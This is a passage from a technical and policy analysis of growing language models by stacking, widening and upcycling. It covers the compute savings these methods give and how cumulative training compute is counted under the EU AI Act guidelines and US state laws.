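Shravan also tried to make the experts of the first mixture differ by transforming the dense block with a singular value decomposition. The loss started near 12, about the same as guessing uniformly among the 131,072 possible tokens (ln 131,072 ≈ 11.8), so the transformation had wiped out what the parent had learned. *SPRI* uses the same decomposition but is designed to keep the experts close to the parent's weights, so Shravan's result counts only against one way of using the decomposition.

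### Stored parameters and compute spent

Copying an expert takes no training compute. LightningLM's last growth step raised its stored parameters from 9.36 to 118.67 billion before the new model had processed any tokens. From the dense seed to the final model, the stored count rose 67-fold and the active count 3.3-fold. Ordinary upcycling also increases the stored count more than the active count, but the gap is smaller. In the models of Liew and colleagues, a layer's feed-forward block has three times as many parameters as its attention block, so having eight experts with two active multiplies the stored parameters by (1 + 8 × 3) / 4 = 6.25 and the active ones by (1 + 2 × 3) / 4 = 1.75.

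For the largest model in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, the three stages together used about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying its 69.1 billion stored parameters by 6 and by all 1 trillion tokens gives 4.1 × 10²³, about 24 times the true total. Counting only the last stage, with the correct active parameters, gives 3.4 × 10²¹, less than a fifth of the true total. An accurate figure requires the active parameter count and token count of every stage, but only the last stage's active parameter count can be read from the finished checkpoint.

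## How much of the parent's training carries over

Growing a model saves compute only if the parent's training replaces training that the large model would otherwise have needed. The amount it replaces varies widely. In one experiment, training a small parent on 10 billion tokens replaced more than 100 billion tokens of training for the large model. A scaling law fitted to other experiments implies that trillions of parent tokens can replace almost nothing.

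### Four operators in two directions

*Stacking Your Transformers*, a 2024 study by Wenyu Du and colleagues that later work builds on, used one setup to compare the main ways of growing a language model. It sorted existing methods into four operators: direct copying, a learned mapping as in LiGO, zeroed outputs, and random weights hidden at first by a mask that then fades.

Each operator was used to grow models in depth and in width, always to 1.1 billion parameters. The parents had about a quarter of the target's parameters, excluding embeddings, and had trained on 10 billion tokens. That took about as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion tokens, so each grown model got 97.5 billion further tokens, while the model trained from scratch got 100 billion. The table shows each grown model's speed-up over training from scratch.

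| Operator | Added depth | Added width |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | +49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned mapping | +48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeroed outputs | +46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random weights | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Depth growth beat width growth by a wide margin, but three of the four depth operators finished within 2.5 points of one another. Du and colleagues call stacking the clear winner. Its average test score of 52.80 supports this, against 51.52 for the learned mapping and 50.12 for training from scratch, but its loss was only slightly lower than the learned mapping's (2.151 against 2.156). Growing the model in a single step may have put the random operator at a disadvantage, since its inventors designed it for many small steps. Width growth has done better in other work, but from parents with far more training, such as the OLMo model that HyperCloning widened, which had been trained on 2.4 trillion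 tokens.

To find out why stacking works, Du and colleagues counted how many neighbouring pairs of layers stay next to each other. When they grew an 8-layer model to 24 layers, stacking kept 91.3% of these pairs and interpolation kept only 30.4%. The two methods did equally well at first, but interpolation later fell behind.

The number of connections kept cannot be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues also tried repeating only part of a six-layer parent. Repeating the last three layers gave one of the best results, while repeating the first three did worse than training from scratch, even though both arrangements kept 74% of their connections. Stacking is also not always better than interpolation. Bu found almost no difference between the two, and *Beyond Sunk Costs* found interpolation better for parents with long training.

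### What a 54.6% speed-up saves

The best-known result in the study concerns a model with 7 billion parameters. Du and colleagues trained a parent with a quarter of its layers on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies and continued training. The grown model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a conventional run reached with 300 billion. They report this as a speed-up of 54.6%, which is easy to misread as a saving of more than half. The two quantities are

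speed-up = 300 / 194 − 1 ≈ 0.546

saving = 1 − 194 / 300 ≈ 0.353

A speed-up of s saves s / (1 + s) of the compute, so a speed-up of 100% halves it. The difference between the two measures matters when comparing papers, because the 45.2% saving reported for bert2BERT would be a speed-up of 82%, well above 54.6%. The random operator's speed-up of −25.7% means that it needed about 35% more compute than training from scratch.

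The 194-billion-token figure includes the parent's training. Du and colleagues state that they always add the parent's compute, so their curves for grown models begin at 2.5 billion tokens. The grown 7-billion-parameter model itself trained on about 191.5 billion tokens. By the formula 6PD, the conventional run took 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, while training the parent and then the grown model took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, 1.3% of it for the parent.

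The saving is proportionally smaller in very long runs. Du and colleagues trained a grown model with 410 million parameters on 750 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 per parameter. Its speed-up was 53.1% at 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion, equivalent to savings of 35% and 24%. The number of tokens saved still rose, from about 139 billion to 166 billion. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the difference in loss and concluded that the benefit would last beyond 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times the length of the run.

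Du and colleagues acknowledge that the runs in all these comparisons ended before the learning rate had completed its planned decline, when jobs with higher priority took over the machines. Much of the late improvement in a run comes as the learning rate falls, so the gap after a complete schedule could be larger or smaller.

### When to grow, and by how much

Du and colleagues looked for the best moment to grow by training parents on 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 billion tokens, stacking them fourfold and comparing the results at equal total compute. Stacking an untrained parent did no better than ordinary training from scratch, so the benefit comes from what the parent has learned and not from the repeated layers as such. One billion tokens were already enough for a clear gain. The loss was lowest at some intermediate amount, which they describe with the formula

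log₁₀ d = 0.88 log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74

where d is the number of parent tokens, N the grown model's parameter count and C the total compute. For a model like Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 11.1 billion parent tokens. For Llama 2 70B it gives 42.5 billion. Because C stands in a denominator, a larger budget calls for a shorter first stage. A model like Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, should grow after only 6.6 billion, or 0.04% of the run. The formula rests on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so these are long extrapolations.

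They recommend a growth factor of four. The best values lay between two and four, but they tested only two model sizes and did not trust the formula they fitted. A two-layer parent stacked 16 times beat training from scratch, while a one-layer parent did worse. Bu's one-layer parents worked well, but Bu grew them 80% of the way through the run. When growth comes early, using a tiny parent saves little compute, and the parent has had little time to learn.

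DeepMind got more mixed results in 2021, when it tried growing models while developing Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A grown model passed its test if, after 300 billion tokens, it was at least as good as one trained from scratch. A model with 417 million parameters passed after being grown to more than three times its size. A model grown from 3 billion to 7.1 billion parameters, with 1.5 times the depth and 1.25 times the width, ended slightly worse than one trained from scratch. Another, grown from about 1.4 billion to 4.6 billion parameters mostly by adding width, was ahead for only the first third of training.

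DeepMind got its best result on a large model by growing depth alone. It duplicated every layer of a 4.5-billion-parameter model, and the resulting 9-billion-parameter model matched one trained from scratch in just under 40% fewer steps. That figure covers only the steps after growth. If the parent was trained on 300 billion tokens, its training used half the compute of a full 9-billion-parameter run on the same number of tokens, which is more than growing it saved.

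Both teams found that adding depth helped more than adding width. But DeepMind saw the gains shrink in larger models, while Du and colleagues saw no decline between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The parents' training may explain part of this difference, since 10 billion tokens is very little for a parent. DeepMind also interpolated layers, while Du and colleagues stacked them, and DeepMind discarded the optimizer state.

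A more recent study attributes a smaller share of the gain to growth. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tuned every design separately and counted compute from the first step. Their grown models start with two copies of a middle group of layers and switch to four partway through training, which makes the model about 1.5 times as deep. A standard transformer trained with 10²⁰ FLOP used 1.55 times as much compute as a grown model that matched its performance.

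Du and colleagues found almost exactly that figure, but most of it came from other features of the design, which also rescales the running vector between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. With these changes and no growth, the advantage was already 1.34. Growth alone therefore contributed a factor of 1.16, a saving of 14%. At 10¹⁸ FLOP it contributed 1.09, or 8%, so the gain rose with scale over the range they tested. Chen and colleagues also show that tuning matters, because reusing the standard transformer's settings for one of the new designs was enough to hide its improvement. Du and colleagues used one set of learning rates for each model size.

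The best time to grow the model was also much later, between half and four-fifths of the way through training, although growing it somewhat earlier or later made little difference. The 2024 rule does not carry over to these runs, which were short, at 5 to 8 tokens per parameter. The largest model grew from 5 to 7.4 billion parameters and trained on roughly 40 billion tokens in total, but under the rule the parent alone would have trained on about 49 billion.

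### A scaling law for two stages of training

Du and colleagues gave nearly all their parents the same short training. Liew and Kato varied it systematically, in more than 450 runs with parents of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of their grown models doubled the parent by stacking or widening and then continued on the same kind of web text. They also continued training some models on code or mathematics without growing them. The final loss follows

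L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens used before growth and D₂ the number used after it. This is the form that Liew, Kato and Takase had found for upcycling.

E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A sets the overall scale. As in the upcycling law, a longer-trained parent gives a better head start, through D₁^(−α₁), but makes further training less effective, through α₃. With Liew and Kato's coefficients for stacking, α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003, doubling D₂ lowers the data-dependent part of the loss by about 3.4% for a parent trained on 10 billion tokens and by 2.5% for one trained on a trillion, compared with 6.2% for a model trained from scratch.

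They compared this law with simpler ones by fitting each to all but one of the results and predicting the one left out. The table gives the typical error, in thousandths, for a parent with 0.1 billion parameters.

| Form of the law | Stacking, twofold | Stacking, fourfold | Widening, twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the interaction α₃ ln D₁ | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Without it | 7.8 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Hybrid: (A·D₁^(−α₁) + F)·D₂^(−α₂) + E | 7.7 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
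| Additive: A·D₁^(−α₁) + F·D₂^(−α₂) + E | 10.3 | 8.9 | 9.9 |

The best-fitting law has five adjustable constants, the same number as the hybrid and additive laws, so extra flexibility does not explain its better fit. Liew and Kato also tried adding D₁ and D₂, which treats a token before growth as equal to a token after it. For twofold stacking, this gave an error of about 0.025, almost nine times that of the best law. The interaction also remained when they grew parents whose learning rate had not yet declined, so the saturation isn't just a result of restarting a finished run.

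It is less certain why a heavily trained parent learns more slowly. Such parents generally had larger gradients in the second stage, which Liew and Kato take as a sign that the parents' weights are in a steep region of the loss where further progress is difficult. The evidence is clearest for continued training on code. For stacked models, the paper's text and its graph caption contradict each other on whether the gradients rise or fall with D₁. The size of the weights and the variance of the training curves showed no clear trend.

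Liew and Kato also built a toy model in which features form a branching tree, with rarer features lying deeper. It reproduces the logarithm in the exponent, but they had to assume that training the parent increases the branching by a power of D₁. The model shows that the law is mathematically natural under that assumption but gives no independent reason to believe the assumption.

### Where training from scratch overtakes growth

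A grown model starts ahead but improves more slowly, so a model trained from scratch should eventually pass it. Liew and Kato saw this when they compared 1-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with models grown from half that size. When the second stage of training, after growth, was short, the grown models did better with every parent they tried. When it was longer, the grown models' losses flattened and the models trained from scratch did better.

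To estimate where this happens for larger models, they fitted laws that include N, the parent's parameter count. For twofold stacking and for training from scratch at the same final size, these are

grown: 33.394 · D₁^(−0.087) · D₂^(−0.119 + 0.003 ln D₁) + 22.471 · N^(−0.173) + 0.041

scratch: 10.383 · D^(−0.092) + 10.085 · (2N)^(−0.105) + 0.041

Take a parent with 100 billion parameters, train it on 13 trillion tokens, stack it to 200 billion and train it on 13 trillion more. Compare it with a 200-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 13 trillion. The laws give

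grown: 1.0237 + 0.2809 + 0.041 ≈ 1.346

scratch: 0.6454 + 0.6562 + 0.041 ≈ 1.343

The losses are practically equal, although both models used 1.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full size and the grown model also inherited 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its parent. The parent's training therefore did not replace any of the full-size training. Liew and Kato put the break-even point for a parent of this size at the same 13 trillion tokens. It comes later for smaller parents, at more than 40 trillion tokens for one with 10 billion parameters. With upcycling, it comes after only a few billion tokens.

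This calculation illustrates the law but is not a forecast, because its parent is a hundred times larger than any in the experiments. The published coefficients are also too coarse for precise work. They give a loss of about 1.96 in a case where Liew and Kato measured 2.19.

According to the law, more parent training lowers the final loss only while α₃ ln D₂ is less than α₁. Beyond D₂ = e^(α₁/α₃), a parent with less training should give the better model, a prediction they tried to test. The published values put this crossover at e²⁹, or about 4 trillion tokens. But the published α₃ of 0.003 is rounded, and the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.0035. Across that range, the crossover falls from 1,300 trillion tokens to 62 billion.

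Liew and Kato looked for the reversal by stacking a 15-million-parameter model and training it on up to 27.7 billion tokens, close to 1,900 for each of the parent's parameters. At 18.5 billion tokens, the model with the least-trained parent was ahead of the one with the most-trained parent, 3.056 to 3.064. At 27.7 billion, the model with the most-trained parent was ahead again, 3.054 to 3.056. The noise, measured by repeating runs with different random seeds, was 0.004 and 0.006, so neither result establishes whether the reversal occurs.

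In a larger model, grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the longer-trained parent kept its advantage through 258 billion tokens of further training, though the advantage shrank, as the law predicts. The difference in loss between models grown from parents trained on 74 and 9 billion tokens fell from 0.0083 after 148 billion tokens of further training to 0.0043 after 258 billion. It is not known whether the loss curves would cross with more training.

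### Compute spent and compute replaced

The return on a parent's training is the compute it replaces divided by the compute used to train the parent. The compute it replaces is the compute used to reach a given loss in a run without the parent, minus the compute used after growth to reach the same loss in a run with it. If the return is above one, growth saves compute even when the parent's training is counted. If it is between zero and one, growth saves compute only when the parent's training isn't counted.

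The table works this out for several of the experiments, using 6PD where a paper gives no direct figure.

| Case | Spent on the parent (FLOP) | Replaced (FLOP) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues: 7 billion parameters, parent trained on 10 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 43 |
| Bu: 7 billion parameters, zero-layer parent | about 3 × 10¹⁹ | up to 1.3 × 10²¹ | up to 47 |
| Chen and colleagues: growth about 70% of the way through | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 |
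| Liew and Kato: raising a 0.5-billion-parameter parent from 9 to 74 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | about 1 × 10²⁰ | about 0.5 |
| Liew and Kato: 100-billion-parameter parent, 13 trillion tokens (extrapolated) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | about 0 | about 0 |

The baselines differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Bu compares the grown model with one of the same size trained from scratch, as do Du and colleagues. Bu's figure is an upper limit because the grown model's loss ended slightly higher. Chen and colleagues use a harder baseline, the best model of any size trained without growth. They also did not try parents as small as Bu's, so the gap between those two rows remains unexplained. The fourth row measures only the effect of the extra 65 billion tokens of parent training, which saved the grown model 14 to 18 billion tokens of its own. That estimate is rough because the losses are noisy.

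Even so, a difference between 43 and zero is too large for the choice of baseline to explain. The first few billion tokens of a small parent's training save many times the compute they use, probably because they teach simple patterns that a large model would need much more compute per token to learn. Later tokens save less, and eventually they may save nothing.

A grown model's cumulative training compute can therefore be lower or higher than the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch. For the 7-billion-parameter model of Du and colleagues, it is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 35% lower. For the 200-billion-parameter model in the worked comparison, it is 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50% higher. A developer can determine the cumulative compute from its records, but the from-scratch figure depends on a second training run that usually never takes place, and on how well that run would have been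 tuned. Any proposal to adjust legal thresholds for such savings would thus have to rely on an estimate.

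## What a compute count misses, and what the rules require

If a regulator treats every declared job (one training run that a developer reports as a unit) as a complete model, the count leaves out whatever compute that model inherited from earlier jobs. The size of the omission depends on four numbers. Suppose a parent with N₁ parameters trained on D₁ tokens, and the grown model, with N₂ parameters, trained on D₂ more. The inherited share of the cumulative training compute is then

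s = N₁D₁ / (N₁D₁ + N₂D₂)

The 6 in the formula 6PD cancels. If g = N₂/N₁ is the growth factor and r = D₂/D₁ is the ratio of the two token counts, the same share is

s = 1 / (1 + g × r)

A doubled model therefore inherits half its compute if it trains on half as many tokens as its parent did.

### Two cases

For example, a developer could start with a parent model that has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, double it to 16 billion parameters, and train the result on 1 trillion more tokens.

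parent: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

after growth: 6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP

The total is 8.16 × 10²³ FLOP, of which the grown model inherits 88%. The new run would need 7.5 trillion tokens to bring the inherited share down to half.

The second case uses the earlier LongCat-Flash estimates of 13.5 billion active parameters and 90 billion training tokens before growth, and 27 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens after. Here g × r is about 444, so the inherited share is 0.2%. The total rounds to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with or without the first stage.

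Both developers doubled a model's size once, so we can infer little from growth alone about how much compute a count would miss. The inherited share is large when the parent was trained for a long time and the grown model has been trained only a little, as is typical when a company grows a finished open model.

### Adding up the stages

For a model grown several times, cumulative training compute is the sum of 6 × parameters × tokens over all stages. A few details can change this total considerably.

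For a mixture of experts, the calculation must use active parameter counts. Suppose a developer trains a dense parent on 1 trillion tokens, upcycles it into eight experts with two active, and trains the result on another half a trillion. With the layer proportions in Liew and colleagues' models, active parameters rise 1.75-fold and stored parameters 6.25-fold. The inherited share of compute is then 53%. Using stored parameters would give 24%, because it would overstate the compute used after growth.

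Freezing the inherited weights reduces the compute used in the second stage, since a frozen weight takes four operations per token instead of six. If the developer in the first case trained only the 8 billion new parameters, the second stage would take 8.0 × 10²² FLOP instead of 9.6 × 10²². Some growth operators also require extra computation, such as the hundred or so steps that fit LiGO's coefficients. This is usually tiny, but it belongs in the total because it helps determine the model's weights.

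Copying a layer twice doesn't double the compute that trained it. SOLAR contains two copies of half of its parent's layers, but the parent's training took place once and enters the sum once. Erben and colleagues apply the same principle to merged models. If several specialised models descend from one base, they count the base once and add the extra training of each descendant. A mixture built like DivMoE, from separately trained copies of one dense model, would then have

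C = C(base) + C(copy 1) + C(copy 2) + … + C(after combination)

But for mixtures assembled from existing models, which they call bootstrapped models, Erben and colleagues suggest using the largest constituent's compute instead of the sum, because such a mixture mostly combines abilities its parts already have. Under this rule, a mixture of ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁶. They acknowledge that a developer could use the rule to hide compute, and say regulators should reconsider it if that happens.

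The two rules give the same figure for inherited compute when a model has only one parent. When it has several, the sum is the better record of the compute that went into it. The maximum may well be a better guide to the model's abilities, since ten similar parents probably learned much the same things. But that is a judgement about capability, which a regulator can make after seeing the sum. A regulator given only the maximum couldn't work out the sum from it.

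Cumulative compute figures also can't simply be added across models that share a parent. If a developer grows one parent into three models, each model's figure includes all of the parent's training. Adding the three figures would count that training three times and overstate the compute the developer used. Compute therefore needs to be tracked separately for models and for data centres.

### Two meanings of training compute in the EU

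The EU's AI Act imposes duties on a model's provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, whose annex contains the formula 6PD, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

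In Annex A.1 of the guidelines, the Commission defines training compute differently depending on whether a model has systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, it counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". To decide whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do, the Commission uses cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

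The cumulative definition clearly covers growth. When a developer integrates existing weights into a model, "for example through weight initialisation", the estimate should include the compute that trained those weights. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, then grows it to 140 billion parameters and trains it on 6 trillion more tokens. The two stages take 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each below 10²⁵, but their total is above it at 1.1 × 10²⁵.

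The company in this example would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total would pass the threshold. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run. If the estimate is below the threshold, it expects them to keep tracking the total while the model is in use. A natural time to recalculate is when a provider decides to grow an existing model. Erben and colleagues recommend the same approach when a second company continues the training, with notification due once it is reasonably certain that the combined compute will exceed the threshold.

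The Commission treats distillation very differently. It excludes the compute that trained the teacher, which the guidelines confusingly call a "parent model". It does count the operations that generate synthetic training data, including samples the developer later discards, unless the data are public. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model from the first case generated a trillion tokens of private training text for another model. At two operations per parameter per token, that would add 1.6 × 10²² FLOP to the other model's total. Copying the 8-billion-parameter model's weights instead would add 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 45 times as much. Distillation can also transfer a good deal of ability, so the gap reflects a choice about what is practical to count more than how much the new model gains.

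The Commission also leaves out evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research. A developer who tries five ways of growing a model and keeps one would therefore count the parent and the successful run, but not the four discarded trials.

Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and must document their assumptions. If a developer reported only the compute used after growth, the error would exceed 30% of that figure whenever the inherited share of the total was above 0.3/1.3, or 23%. In the first case, the true total is 8.5 times the compute of the final run. In the LongCat-like case, leaving out the small model would make no practical difference. However, the margin is meant to cover uncertainty in the estimate, and a known stage should be counted even if it is small.

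### The 16-billion-parameter model under the EU rules

The first case falls far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the definition for models without systemic risk applies. It is less clear whether this definition includes the parent's training. That training updated the weights that the grown model starts from, but it did so in a smaller model, and the sentence about initialization appears only in the explanation of cumulative compute. This matters because the final run, at 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, is just under the 10²³ level, while the total is eight times that level.

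If one company does both stages, other parts of the guidelines largely settle the question. The Commission interprets "model" broadly, so anything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle. It mentions distillation and merging as techniques that make narrower definitions difficult. It doesn't mention growth, but the same reasoning fits. The 16-billion-parameter model would then be a later stage of the 8-billion-parameter one, which was already a general-purpose model, and the provider would have to keep its documentation up to date.

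A second company that grows the model is a "downstream modifier". The Commission considers it the provider of the modified model only if it causes a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses compute: the modification must take more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the notation used above, that means

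N₂D₂ > N₁D₁ / 3

which is the same as an inherited share below 75%. The model in the first case inherits 88%, so by this test the second company does not become a provider.

The one-third rule has a fallback for modifiers who do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. They compare their own compute with a third of 10²³ FLOP if the original model has no systemic risk, and with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if it does. The table shows how the result for the first case depends on who grew the model and what they know.

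| Situation | Compute compared (FLOP) | Level (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, one lifecycle | 8.2 × 10²³ | 10²³ | General-purpose model; the company is already its provider |
| Second company, parent's compute known | 9.6 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²³ | Second company is not a provider |
| Second company, parent's compute unknown | 9.6 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | Second company is a provider |
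| Treated as a new model, final run only | 9.6 × 10²² | 10²³ | Just below the level for a general-purpose model |

The second and third rows describe the same training run. The fallback will often be unnecessary, because anyone who knows the parent's size and token count can apply the formula. But a provider that releases a model without systemic risk under a free and open licence does not have to draw up the technical documentation that would normally include the compute figure. A company that grows an open model may therefore have no official figure to start from.

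The reading in the last row is possible but weak, because it treats the grown model as new when deciding who is responsible for it but ignores most of the training that made it useful. The 10²³ level is also only indicative. The Commission says a model below it is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which a model grown from a strong 8-billion-parameter parent almost certainly can.

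The reasoning behind the one-third rule also fits growth poorly. The Commission chose a relative limit because the compute needed for a given modification usually rises in proportion to the model's size, so a fixed amount of new data would count equally for small and large models. This assumes that the model stays the same size. A company that continues training the 8-billion-parameter model reaches the limit after 5 trillion tokens. If it doubles the model's size first, it reaches the limit after 2.5 trillion. Reaching it sooner may be reasonable, since adding 8 billion parameters is itself a substantial change, but the Commission evidently wrote the rule with fine-tuning in mind.

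Omitting earlier compute from the record can also make the rules stricter for the next developer, who had no part in the omission. Suppose a third company modifies the 16-billion-parameter model using 10²³ FLOP. If the original compute is recorded as 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the limit is 2.7 × 10²³ and the company stays below it. If the record includes only the last run, the limit falls to 3.2 × 10²² and the company becomes a provider.

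A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has limited duties unless the model poses systemic risk. In its answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission explains that such a company only has to document its own changes and the new training data. The record of a grown model's compute can therefore be split between two companies' files, one for each stage. To calculate the total, a regulator would need both files and some indication that they belong together.

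### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

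The EU has also amended the AI Act. The changes that 高 (2026) describes for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, postpone rules for high-risk systems and ban certain systems that generate sexual material, but they don't concern training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from the Commission's method of counting needs a good argument.

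Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies the 2027 deadline to the whole lifecycle of such a model. If growth by the same provider continues the lifecycle, as the guidelines suggest, a newly grown version of an older model might also have until 2027, though the guidelines do not discuss this case.

Developers may have to keep compute records for many years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the AI Office can impose a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. A parent model may already be several years old when a developer grows it, so the relevant training logs could be more than ten years old before that period ends.

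### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The law doesn't mention growth, but enlarging a model and training all its weights again is surely a material modification. If a developer trained a parent with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 4 × 10²⁵ after growing it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would cover the model.

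The answer is less certain if the parent model came from someone else. The original run still seems to count towards the new model's total. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", and that term's definition refers to the computing power the person has used or intends to use. A company that used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to grow another company's model could argue that it had not itself used enough to qualify. The EU's guidelines do have a rule for this situation, though it gives odd results in some cases.

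New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and had a separate provision for models distilled from frontier models. Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. Where the definitions match, both states should treat a grown model the same way, with the same uncertainty about parent models from other companies.

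The literature still cites two earlier American texts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023 without explaining how to count later modifications, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. SB 53 has no such condition and adds the compute of the original training run to that of later work.

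### A lower threshold for grown models

Even a complete compute count may not be an equally good guide to the abilities of grown and conventional models. If growth saves compute, a grown model can reach the same ability with a lower total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) distinguishes this problem from the simpler one of adding up the stages.

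An analysis of the AI Act, written before the Commission published its guidelines, concluded that the word "cumulative" probably covers a model whose stages exceed the threshold only when their compute is added together. The guidelines have since confirmed this. The analysis also concluded that the law does not address a grown model whose total compute stays below the threshold when an equally capable model trained from scratch would exceed it.

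Their remedy is a lower threshold for grown models. If growth saves a fraction σ of the compute, the equivalent of a threshold T is

T′ = T × (1 − σ)

Pistillo and Villalobos take a range of 20% to 76% for σ from several studies. For grown models in the EU, they propose a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to a saving of half, or a more cautious 2 × 10²⁴, based on the top of the range. Their figures for the United States are ten times higher because they worked from the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110.

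The top of the range comes from a method called Mango, which saved 76.4% on a small vision transformer. The same method saved 39.2% on BERT-Base. Such savings also often leave out the parent's training, as LiGO's did, so they are unsuitable for adjusting a cumulative threshold, where the total includes that training.

The table applies the formula to results that include the parent's compute. The last result is an extrapolation, and the others come from models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

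| Evidence | Saving | Equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 35% | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chen and colleagues, growth alone at 10²⁰ FLOP | 14% | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Mallik and colleagues, 20 tokens per parameter | none | no reduction |
| Liew and Kato, 100-billion-parameter parent | −50% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

None of these results supports a threshold as low as 5 × 10²⁴. In the last row, the grown model used 50% more compute than an equally good model trained from scratch, so equal treatment would require a higher threshold. Savings vary too much for any single value of σ to represent them.

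A special threshold for grown models would also make the legal result depend on whether growth happened at all, however little it contributed. Under the cautious version of the proposal, the LongCat-like model, with a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed this threshold, which would apply only because of a first stage that supplied 0.2% of the model's compute. A model trained at full size throughout with the same total would very likely have similar abilities, but would remain well below the ordinary threshold.

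The inherited share of compute doesn't determine the saving either, so a regulator couldn't fix this by basing the discount on that share. In Du and colleagues' largest experiment, the parent supplied 1.3% of the compute and growth saved 35%, while in the extrapolation from Liew and Kato, the parent supplied a third and growth saved nothing.

Pistillo and Villalobos are right that a fixed threshold misses efficient models. But growth is only one source of efficiency, alongside better data, better tuning and distillation, and the AI Act has more general remedies. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. Designation would deal directly with a grown model that turned out to be unusually capable.

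Erben and colleagues, by contrast, recommend raising the general threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they expect the present one to capture too many models for regulators to examine properly. They also propose reviewing it twice a year. They point out that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. Any change to the general threshold would apply to both grown and conventional models, and nobody would need to estimate how much compute growing a model had saved.

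### Parents that anyone can download

The Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights, no matter who trained them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a developer should count all the compute it used to produce the final system, including data preparation and the training of any teacher used for distillation. But they exempt openly available existing resources, including parent models, because records for these resources are often poor and anyone can already obtain the abilities they provide.

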